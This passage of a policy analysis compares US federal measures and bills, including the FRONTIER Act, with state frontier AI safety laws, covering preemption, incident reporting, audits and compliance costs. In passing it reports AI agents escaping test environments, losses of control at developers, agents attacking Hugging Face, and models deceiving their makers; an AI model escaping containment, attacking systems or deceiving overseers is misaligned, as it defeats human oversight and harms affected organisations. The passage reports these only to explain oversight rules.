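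The directive's legality is doubtful. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one. Mayer Brown notes that a bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but Lutnick's withdrawal of it may have left the court with little to decide.

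The government also hadn't published a standard that developers could check beforehand. Just Security describes the choice of Anthropic as unexplained, and reports speculation that the administration singled it out because of an earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk. The models' hacking abilities were also a serious concern, so the dispute doesn't prove a political motive. A public rule applied to every developer would have made such a motive easier to rule out.

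Bullock calls the episode a de facto licensing regime with no due process for the company, and thinks it shows the need for legislation whether or not the decision was wise. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process grounded in technical facts, as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

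The letter may also have made voluntary requests harder to refuse. On June 26 another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, and said the government had requested this. It might have agreed without the letter, but any developer considering a refusal that month knew that Commerce had just shut foreign users out of a competitor's products.

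### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page statement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: a company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently, and a board committee receives reports from all three.

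The accord is broader than state law in one way. The companies promised to ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, and that promise applies even when no one dies and no property is damaged. It would cover the escapes from test environments that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026, many of which may fall outside the states' definition of a critical safety incident.

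The accord's weak point is enforcement. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and none of the four layers includes a report to the government or the public. Six weeks after the signing, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

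A broken promise could still have legal consequences. If a company told customers that an outside auditor had checked its safeguards when none had, the FTC or a state attorney general could sue for deception, much as California has sued OpenAI over its public statements about safety. But someone would first have to discover that the claim was false. The signatories left room for a legal duty later, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

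### The two Super Intelligence bodies

On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what role the federal government should play. It answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

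The force will consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, among others, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Developers have no duty to give it information or follow its advice. Its report could lead to firmer rules, but the force is only a planning body for now. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and Michael reflects an effort to treat model safety as a national security matter, which favors secrecy and gives less attention to consumer protection and civil rights.

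The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force has more legal power because its members can bring cases under existing law. The department, under Attorney General Todd Blanche, created it in an October 13 memo and announced it on November 5. According to MeriTalk, the task force coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, recommends priorities and writes guidance for prosecutors. The memo focuses on misuse of AI by foreign governments, criminals, and companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct.

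Trump's June order had already directed prosecutors to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers. Computer crime laws bind everyone, including developers, but they punish misconduct after the fact and don't require safety testing. They also generally require intent, so prosecutors would probably have difficulty charging a developer whose agent broke out of a test without being told to.

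The new task force also absorbed the AI task force created in January to challenge state AI laws, so it now coordinates both federal prosecutions of AI crime and federal lawsuits against state AI rules. It also advises on proposals that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". According to National Law Review (2026), one part of the memo is likely to slow investigations, because the task force may ask prosecutors to notify it before they open a case, bring charges or settle. Companies' lawyers can then argue against a case to the task force as well as to the prosecutors.

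### What the change of tone changed in law

Bullock says the administration's attitude changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company at first offered it only to selected partners. For months before that, he says, officials had dismissed national security concerns about AI, and their work on AI had mostly consisted of trying to preempt state safety laws. After the announcement, some officials discussed requiring a license before a model's release, much as the FDA approves drugs.

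Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Trump backed away from an expected order in May over concerns about regulation. He signed a voluntary version in June. In September, the administration came under pressure after reports of AI agents escaping their makers' control and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who issued a public warning. It responded similarly, with an accord that left the companies in charge. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

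The legal changes were small. Agencies gained new tasks, and Commerce claimed a power over AI models that it then stopped using against Anthropic. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, a change that does not affect their duties. A commentator in CPO Magazine wrote that the June order did not create a binding regime or national standard, or displace any state rules. The December 2025 order against state AI laws remained the administration's policy.

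### Comparing federal measures with state duties

The largest gap is in publication, because no federal measure requires a safety framework or a model report. If the state laws lapsed, companies could again choose whether to publish them. CAISI's reports might have given the public information independent of the companies' own accounts, but the center no longer releases them.

No federal measure described here requires a developer to report a critical safety incident. Neither the June order nor the accord would have required OpenAI to tell federal officials about the losses of control it disclosed to California, and states have no federal reporting rule they could accept in place of their own.

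The comparison is closer for audits. Six companies have promised outside audits, and the Illinois requirement doesn't start until 2028, so the accord could produce audits sooner. However, a company under the accord can limit what its evaluator sees, keep the findings private or end the arrangement. The Illinois law is written to prevent all three.

Bullock notes that there is no federal AI whistleblower statute. If California's SB 53 lapsed, other state law would still protect an employee who reported a violation of federal law, but an employee who warned officials about a catastrophic danger that broke no law would lose SB 53's specific protection.

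The main difference in penalties is that states can fine a developer for an ordinary breach, such as a missed report, while federal officials have no equivalent fine for one that refuses a review or ignores the accord. The state fines are modest. Unless the developer has also broken some other law, federal officials can either accept the refusal or try another emergency restriction like the one on Fable 5, which would be hard to justify for anything short of a serious threat.

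## What would the bills in Congress remove, and what would they put in its place?

Proposals in Congress range from banning most state AI laws and putting nothing in their place to replacing state frontier safety laws with federal duties that are stricter in most respects. Congress has passed none of them. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would indefinitely bar states from requiring developers to disclose catastrophic risks, hire auditors or report incidents. It would instead create federal versions of all three duties and let the Commerce Department halt a dangerous model. One of the bill's two main authors now wants it to leave stricter state laws in place.

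| Proposal | State rules it would bar | Duration | What states would keep | Federal duties for developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, struck July 1, 2025 | Laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Ten years | Generally applicable laws and laws that facilitate AI | None |
| White House framework, March 20, 2026 | Regulation of AI development | Left to Congress | General fraud laws; protection of children and consumers | No detailed duties |
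| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models | Three years | Generally applicable laws; rules on activities after release | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days, audits every six months |
| FRONTIER Act, July 23, 2026 | "New substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | No end date | Generally applicable laws; rules on use; protection of minors; states' own use of AI | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports within 72 hours, yearly audits, extra assessments of the largest developers |
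| Trahan's outline, November 19, 2026 | Less protective rules in the same three areas | Not announced | All of the above, plus stricter state rules | Similar, with wider incident reporting and new duties on AI that helps build AI |

### The moratorium and the White House framework

The moratorium had the widest reach. The Future of Privacy Forum describes its wording as covering AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems. It would therefore have stopped states from enforcing a frontier safety law, a rule on biased hiring software or a limit on automated insurance decisions. Bullock says it would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing". Its backers tried cutting the term from ten years to five before the Senate removed the moratorium.

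Opponents expected the moratorium proposal to return. In a letter dated November 26, 2025, members of Congress told party leaders that they strongly opposed adding a moratorium to the annual defense bill (Office of Congresswoman Doris Matsui, 2025). The final bill did not include one.

The White House framework contained no bill text, so nobody can say exactly which state laws it would have displaced. Broadband Breakfast reports that EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". House Democrats responded with a bill to prohibit any federal preemption of state AI laws, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii filed a companion bill, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech bills of the week* (2026). Such a law would restrain agencies more than Congress, because a later Congress could override it.

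### What the Great American AI Act draft offered

The June draft was the first of these proposals to offer states' residents something substantial in return. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered its release on June 4. Obernolte had supported the moratorium, while Trahan had favored stronger oversight of AI. According to Bullock, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model.

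The draft would "elevate leading state-level transparency, auditing, and whistleblower" laws into national standards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Much of its text on safety frameworks and model reports came almost word for word from SB 53. Its audits would have been more demanding than those in Illinois because large developers would have needed one every six months from an independent verification organization. The government licenses these private bodies to judge developers' safety work.

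CAISI would have changed the most. It is now a voluntary testing center with about $10 million a year and no statutory basis. The draft would have moved it out of the standards institute it now belongs to, made it a regulator and given it $100 million a year. It could have licensed auditors, revoked their licenses, written conflict-of-interest rules and set minimum requirements for each audit. The Commerce Department could also have set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of safety frameworks. It could have used that power, which California lacks, to make xAI publish a more detailed framework.

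Bullock acknowledges that all this depends on competent administration, and that Commerce Secretary Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. He still thinks it would help to have the powers in law for officials who want to use them. He also found gaps in the draft. CAISI could have penalized a developer for failing to hire an auditor, but the draft left unclear what would happen if the developer hired one and ignored its advice. The whistleblower section protected only employees who reported a violation of federal law.

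The draft's incident reporting rules were stricter than the state laws in some ways and weaker in others. Developers would have had to report a theft or loss of control even if nobody was hurt, which the states do not require. But they would have had 15 days to report, as in California, instead of the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow. They also would not have had to report that a model had deceived them.

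### How a few words decide which laws survive

To decide whether a federal statute displaces a state law, a court starts with the text of the preemption clause. Bullock compares three wordings for such a clause.

- "Relating to" is the broadest. It covers any state law that has a connection with AI or refers to it, which could include a rule for landlords who use screening software.
- "Expressly regulates", from the CAN-SPAM Act on commercial email, is narrow. A court asks only whether the state law names and regulates the forbidden subject on its face.
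- "Specifically regulating", the phrase in the June draft, falls somewhere between them. No existing preemption statute uses it, so courts would have no direct precedent.

Bullock expects courts to apply a functional test to the June draft's phrase, asking what a state law makes companies do in practice, whatever it claims to regulate. His main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk when they reached the slaughterhouse. Federal law barred states from adding their own requirements for how slaughterhouses operate. California argued that it was regulating sales, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by writing it as a ban on selling the meat.

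The same reasoning could apply to AI. Suppose a state prohibits companies from offering a chatbot that encourages self-harm, and the only practical way to comply is to retrain the underlying model. The law is written as a rule about offering chatbots, but in effect it regulates training. The draft defined "development" to include training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, so a court might hold that the draft preempted the chatbot law.

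On this reading, the draft would have preempted much more than the three frontier safety laws. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly have preempted a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, California's AB 2013, and the replacement for Colorado's AI Act. He is unsure whether it would have preempted child safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's.

Supporters read the clause more narrowly. The office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan said states would "retain full power to determine how AI is deployed and used", including in hiring, housing, health care and chatbots. Some commentators argued that the clause would displace only SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and later laws like them. Bullock says trading those laws for strong federal versions would be a very reasonable compromise, but doubts that a court would read the draft that narrowly.

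The supporters have some good arguments. The draft protected laws on "post-deployment activities", and the word "specifically" must exclude something. The clause in *National Meat* was also broader than the draft's, and Bullock concedes the same about the statutes he draws on. The case therefore shows that a court can look past a state law's label, but not how far this draft would have reached. The uncertainty alone would have done harm, since a state might have stopped enforcing a chatbot law while the lawsuits ran.

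The sponsors dealt with much of this problem when they rewrote the bill. Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers, but only in three areas: risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. A state rule on training data counts as risk transparency only if it relates to catastrophic risk. Most of the laws on Bullock's list would therefore probably survive. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill because of the change, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

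The word "new" also makes the clause's scope uncertain. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. But states enacted all three before the bill was introduced, so a state could argue that their obligations aren't new. Developers would answer that the clause bars states from enforcing rules as well as adopting them, and that it would achieve little if it spared the main laws in its field. The developers' reading is probably better, but Congress could remove the doubt by deleting "new".

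### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The bill has three tiers of duties. All frontier developers, defined by a threshold of 10^26 operations, would have to publish model reports and report critical safety incidents. "Large" developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and register with the federal government. "Very large" developers, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would need continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization.

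These tiers differ from the states' $500 million revenue test. A company that has spent $3 billion on AI and has $100 million in revenue would owe the full framework and audit under the federal bill but not under state law. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue and $700 million in AI spending over three years owes both under state law but would owe neither under the federal bill, so it would no longer have to be audited.

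The duty to report incidents is probably the bill's clearest improvement on state law. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. Any loss of control of a frontier model would count, even if it caused no death or injury, and the bill has no exception for losses of control during testing. OpenAI would probably have had to report many of the 80-odd incidents it disclosed to California only during an investigation.

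The yearly audit closely follows the Illinois one and shares its weakness, which is that the developer chooses and pays an auditor who needs no license. The second layer is stricter. At least every six months, a licensed verification organization would assess whether a very large developer's safety measures are adequate, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The government could revoke the organization's license if models it had approved proved inadequately protected, which would give it a reason to be strict even with a client who pays well.

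The following steps would apply after a critical assessment.

1. The organization sends its report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer describes what it has done or intends to do about any recommended corrections.
3. Within another 7 days, the organization gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. If the organization concludes at any point that inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

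The bill would fine a developer that failed to respond, but wouldn't directly fine one that responded inadequately. Officials could fill part of this gap by writing rules on when a developer must take corrective action. Otherwise, Bullock's complaint about the June draft still applies to dangers that are serious but not imminent.

#### The new regulator

The FRONTIER Act gives most of the powers that the draft had given to CAISI to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, and doesn't mention CAISI. The under secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would have to review them every year. The sponsors' summary describes developers' frameworks as conforming to those requirements. But the section that sets out the duty and its penalties doesn't refer to the requirements, so a developer could dispute whether it can be fined for not meeting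 them.

The bill also drops the draft's $100 million a year for CAISI and sets no budget for the under secretary. Its fees on developers would cover only the registration system. Unless Congress funded the rest separately, the new office might not have enough staff to review the reports it received.

Any state attorney general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules. Ohio, for example, has no frontier safety law, but its attorney general could gain powers that only three states have given their officials. Fines could also be larger, up to $1 million per violation per day. But if the US attorney general sued first, even with a weak case, states could not sue over the same violations until that case ended.

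#### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only with new findings. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. Anyone who violated an order could be fined up to $10 million a day.

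No state has a comparable power. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June 2026, Commerce could not have used export controls against Anthropic for that reason. It would have had to explain the basis for the order to the company in writing and give it a chance to be heard.

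### What the FRONTIER Act would leave uncovered

States might lose their rules before the federal ones began. Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would take effect when the president signed the bill, but large developers would have a year before they needed a federal safety framework or audit. The government would have 180 days to set up the incident reporting system. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, California would lose the power to enforce its framework requirement that day, and the federal requirement would begin on March 1, 2028. Companies would probably leave their existing frameworks online during that year, but no law would require companies to follow them.

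The ban on state reporting rules also covers more companies than the federal reporting duty does. Section 9 defines a developer as any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, and it bars states from requiring reports of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". If a state required AI companies to report cases in which a small model encouraged adults to harm themselves, its rule might therefore be preempted, even though no federal law would require such reports. The state could argue that the ban doesn't cover small models, because the provision's heading refers to "frontier AI". The exception for minors would protect a similar rule about children.

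The most obvious omission is protection for whistleblowers. The bill drops the June draft's section on retaliation. Any member of the public could report a critical safety incident in confidence, so Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* slightly overstates the problem when it objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes more exactly that employees could use that channel, but nothing in the bill would stop their employer from firing them for it. A separate bill from Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect people who disclose a substantial and specific danger even if no law has been broken.

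California's and Illinois's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because a ban on retaliation isn't a rule about developer disclosures, audits or incident reports. The bill would not extend those protections to employees in the other 48 states.

Section 9(b) doesn't expressly bar heavier safety duties. It covers what developers must disclose, have checked and report, but not what they must do to make a model safe. A state could argue that it could still require a shutdown switch, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done, or require developers to isolate the computers on which they test AI agents. Developers would reply that such rules obstruct a federal scheme that leaves emergency decisions to the commerce secretary. They could also point out that the savings clause for state rules on AI use doesn't protect rules that impose duties on how developers train or release models.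 The outcome would depend on implied preemption, which is hard to predict.

### A faster deadline and an Illinois audit under each proposal

Suppose a thief steals a model's weights and uses the model to attack a hospital network, injuring several patients. The developer, one of the largest, discovers this at noon on June 1, 2028, after the immediate danger has passed. New York requires a report within 72 hours. Another state has passed a law requiring one within 48 hours. Illinois requires a yearly audit.

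| Law in force | New York's 72-hour deadline | The other state's 48-hour deadline | Illinois's yearly audit | What the developer would owe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws only | Applies | Applies | Applies | First report by noon on June 3; a yearly audit |
| Moratorium | Barred | Barred | Barred | Neither |
| White House framework | Probably barred | Probably barred | Probably barred | Whatever Congress chose to require |
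| Great American AI Act draft | Probably barred | Probably barred | Probably barred | Report by June 16; an audit every six months |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Barred | Barred | Barred | Report by noon on June 4; a yearly audit and assessments at least every six months |
| Trahan's outline | Probably makes no difference | Probably survives | Unclear | First report by noon on June 3; federal audits and perhaps the Illinois one |

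Under the June draft, the government might not have learned of the attack until June 16, but auditors would have visited twice as often. A state might have kept its own reporting deadline by arguing that theft and misuse of a released model are "post-deployment activities", though that argument would fail if the thief took an unreleased model.

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the federal deadline would replace New York's, which is the same length. The state that chose 48 hours would lose its faster deadline. The federal audit would be similar to Illinois's, and the extra assessments would make oversight of this developer stricter. Illinois could still sue over violations by opting in to the federal system, but it could no longer improve the audit.

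Developers could also avoid most of the duplicate paperwork without preemption. The state laws already allow equivalent federal reports to substitute for state ones, so New York could accept the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour report even if Congress left the RAISE Act in force.

### The effect on laws that states have not written

Bullock considers the loss of future laws more important than the loss of existing ones. He says that SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 were meant as foundations, and that states would probably pass stronger laws from 2027 to 2029 as the risks became harder to deny. A three-year ban that began in early 2027 would cover almost exactly that period. He worries more that Congress, which finds it much harder to pass AI laws than states do, would leave a 2026 framework in place long after it became inadequate.

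Fiefia, the Utah legislator, made a similar point at a December 1 panel: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Keith reports this as a criticism of the FRONTIER Act, but the three-year term is in the June draft. The bill as introduced has no end date, and Broadband Breakfast notes that it would bar the core of Fiefia's HB 286.

The sponsors therefore narrowed the ban and made it permanent. This is better for a state that wants to regulate chatbots or hiring software, but worse for one that wants to improve its frontier safety law in 2031. The advantage of a temporary ban is that Congress would have to act again to continue preemption. Congress could extend the ban, but states would at least have a chance to show that the federal rules had fallen behind.

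The FRONTIER Act could adapt somewhat without a new statute, because the under secretary would update the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. But the under secretary could raise the computing and revenue thresholds, not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, those models could fall outside the federal rules until Congress changed the definition. States could try to cover them, at least with transparency rules, because the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models. States would have more difficulty requiring incident reports, because section 9(b) bans those rules more broadly.

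### Who would decide that a state law is "more protective"

Trahan's November outline would turn section 9(b) into a federal floor, but her office has released only a summary, Broadband Breakfast reports. Whoever has to compare the state and federal laws would have considerable power over the result.

New York's incident rule could be hard to compare with a federal one. If another bill set a federal deadline of five days, New York's 72-hour deadline would look more protective. But New York counts a loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, while the FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control. A court would keep New York's rule if it compared only the deadlines, but if it compared the reporting duties as a whole, it might decide that the federal rule protects people better and strike down New York's rule, including the 72-hour deadline.

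Illinois's audit raises the same problem. The FRONTIER Act would be stricter for the largest developers because it would add assessments every six months. Illinois's law is stricter for a company with $600 million in revenue and modest AI spending, because that company would not need a federal audit. A floor could preserve the Illinois audit where it is stricter only if the laws were compared company by company, rather than as whole statutes.

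If Congress didn't say who decides whether a state law is more protective, judges would decide when a developer sued a state or contested a fine. That would be slow, and courts in different parts of the country could disagree. Congress could instead give the decision to the Commerce Department, which has more technical knowledge than judges do. But the department answers to a president who wants state AI laws to be minimally burdensome, and a commerce secretary who shares that view might rarely find a state law more protective.

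Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, suggested at the December panel that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave direct contradictions to ordinary conflict preemption. This would avoid much of this difficulty, because a judge would look only for a conflict between the two laws, without ranking them by how well they protect people. A state's 48-hour deadline would usually survive alongside a federal 72-hour one. Companies that want a single set of rules would get much less from this approach than from a ceiling.

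### Where the bills stand after the elections

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on H.R. 9925 since the House referred it to two committees on July 23. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, pressed in August for a committee vote in September and, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for new language on containing AI models. If the bill isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

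The November elections improved the prospects of a floor. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They cite Politico's report that Trahan may advance the rewritten bill without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems do most of the work of developing their successors (recursive self-improvement). Neither the June draft nor the FRONTIER Act as introduced includes a specific duty on this.

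The floor would need more than a House majority to become law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so even if all Democrats voted together, they would need at least four Republicans. Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. Republican negotiators may therefore be able to demand a ceiling, or a list of state laws to override, in exchange for their votes.

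State legislatures may act before Congress does. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and many states begin their sessions in January, when New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect. Each new frontier safety law would be another rule for Congress to match or displace, and another reason for developers to want a federal bill.

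## Is one national standard better for safety, as its supporters argue?

One national standard would probably be better for safety if a competent federal regulator enforced duties at least as strong as the states'. The federal government has classified intelligence, testing programs and experienced rule writers that states lack. Supporters talk more about cost, but that argument is weak for the frontier safety laws, which cover only a few very large companies and barely conflict with one another. None of these arguments is a good reason to remove state duties before federal ones exist.

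### Costs and small firms

The White House says differing state rules slow innovation. In the Associated Press's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026), David Sacks, then its AI adviser, blamed "a growing patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes" for endangering America's lead in AI. In NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, said innovators need certainty about how they can develop products and only Congress can provide it.

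Every new law costs companies money. Even if a company already does what the law requires, its lawyers have to read it, compare definitions and follow amendments. Those costs are much the same for a firm of 20 people as for one of 20,000, so they hurt small firms more. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, warned in December that states could define AI products differently and that some services might leave states where compliance became too difficult. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, says 65% of small businesses worry about rising litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws.

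Most of this evidence concerns laws other than the frontier safety laws. Crenshaw's example is a California privacy rule on algorithms, which affects companies that use AI in fields such as finance, health care and hiring. It is projected to cost businesses more than half a billion dollars. The frontier safety laws impose no duties on a clinic that uses a chatbot or a startup that builds an app on someone else's model.

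Training a model above the laws' computing threshold costs tens of millions of dollars, and the heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed three models over the computing threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, according to CSIS. That count is probably too low, because developers often keep their computing totals secret, but the laws still affect few companies. A well-funded startup with little revenue could cross the computing threshold, but it would not face the heaviest duties or the civil penalties.

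### How far the three state laws conflict

Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, found that the two laws define catastrophic risk identically and have largely identical requirements for safety frameworks. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York's law uses the word "handles", which Gluck thinks may make no practical difference. Illinois copied most of these duties. A developer can obey all three laws by following the strictest version of each duty.

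| Duty | Where the states differ | How a developer can satisfy all three |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | New York wants more detail | Publish one detailed framework |
| Incident report | Deadlines range from 72 hours in New York to 15 days in California | Report to all three within 72 hours |
| Registration | Only New York requires it | File an ownership statement there every two years |
| Independent audit | Only Illinois requires it | Hire one auditor a year from 2028 |
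| Whistleblower protection | New York's act has none | Apply one policy to all employees |

The duplicate work is still a nuisance. A developer has to send similar reports to three state offices, and New York can fine it $1,000 a day for failing to file the ownership statement. But states could reduce this paperwork by accepting one another's reports, as they have already agreed to do with equivalent federal ones.

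The patchwork argument is stronger as a prediction. CSIS describes a pending Michigan bill that would use computing costs instead of the 10^26 threshold, so it could cover cheaper models. The bill would also let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. If 20 states each wrote their own definitions, developers would find it harder to follow the strictest rule because they couldn't easily tell which one it was.

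Even with a federal standard, developers would face more than one set of rules. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers gives companies 2, 5, 10 or 15 days to report an incident, depending on the harm. An American company that follows the code would still need a second reporting system.

### The $600 billion estimate

The largest figure in the debate comes from CCIA, which, according to CFO Dive, lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. In its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), chief economist Trevor Wagener estimates how much the federal government would save through 2035 if Congress preempted state AI laws.

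1. The government spends about $126 billion a year on professional services such as consulting, or roughly $1.3 trillion over ten years.
2. Workers who use AI are 15% more productive, and uniform rules would increase AI use at these firms by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% gain in productivity. If contractors pass it on as lower prices, the government saves $39 billion.
3. AI raises GDP by 1.5% by 2035, which is about $660 billion in that year.
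4. Federal revenue averages 17.3% of GDP, so the extra growth brings in $561 billion over the decade.

The $561 billion figure depends on crediting preemption with AI's entire effect on the economy. Wagener compares a standard forecast of GDP with GDP under preemption, and the gap in 2035 is the full 1.5%. That would be right only if state laws would otherwise stop AI from adding anything to GDP for ten years.

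The 1.5% figure comes from *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), which compares an economy that adopts AI with one that has no AI. Its model has no variable for state regulation. If state laws reduced AI's contribution by 10%, preemption would raise about $56 billion in revenue. If they reduced it by 1%, preemption would raise less than $6 billion. Arnon's very preliminary estimate is that all of AI could cut federal deficits by $400 billion over the same decade, which is less than the amount CCIA attributes to preemption alone.

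The smaller part of the estimate is also generous. A 3% gain requires AI to spread to an additional 20% of all the work these contractors do. If AI is instead used in 30% of their work today and its use grows by a fifth, to 36%, productivity would rise by 0.9% and the saving would be about $12 billion.

Six months earlier, Wagener's CCIA paper *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the savings at up to $269 billion. The total more than doubled by November because Wagener used a different forecast of AI's effect on growth, even though the estimated procurement savings fell from $65 billion to $39 billion. Broadband Breakfast notes that the newer figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

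The estimate also covers every state law that targets AI. CCIA counted 1,134 bills and 131 enacted laws in 2025, using data last updated on July 10 of that year. The count appears to include none of the three frontier safety laws, because California enacted SB 53 in September and New York and Illinois acted later. Some of the other laws may well slow AI adoption, but CCIA's total cannot be used to estimate the cost of publishing a safety framework.

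### Outside estimates of compliance costs

Independent estimates of the work needed to comply with frontier safety laws are scarce. The closest is from a critic of New York's bill at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative-leaning think tank. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used several leading language models to estimate from the bill's text how many hours a developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

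At $200 an hour, the highest of those figures is $562,000, or about 0.1% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. Even if each of the three states imposed that cost separately, the total would be under $2 million. Rinehart was also estimating the cost of a stricter bill than the one New York enacted, one that required regular outside audits and banned deploying "unreasonably" risky models.

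This estimate is rough. It counts hours of work but not auditors' fees or any income a company loses by delaying a release, and asking language models is an unusual way to estimate a law's cost. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls compliance cost estimates in general "notoriously unreliable". But the true cost would have to be at least ten times the estimate to be a serious burden for companies of this size.

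Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, applied the same approach to a broader bill, AB 1018, and estimated much higher costs of $2 million to $6 million per firm over a decade. AB 1018 would have regulated automated systems that make important decisions about people, and its definitions were so wide that the state's water board warned they might cover Excel workbooks. Small firms have a legitimate complaint about laws like this, but that complaint supports a national rule on automated decisions far more than it supports preempting SB 53.

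### When one state regulates the whole country

Another argument for a national standard is democratic. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country and can't cheaply train another for Ohio, so the strictest state can set the rules for everyone. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* concludes that SB 53 effectively sets a national compliance standard. The law therefore affects people in Ohio, who can't vote against the California legislators who wrote it. Those legislators also have little reason to care about costs that fall on other states.

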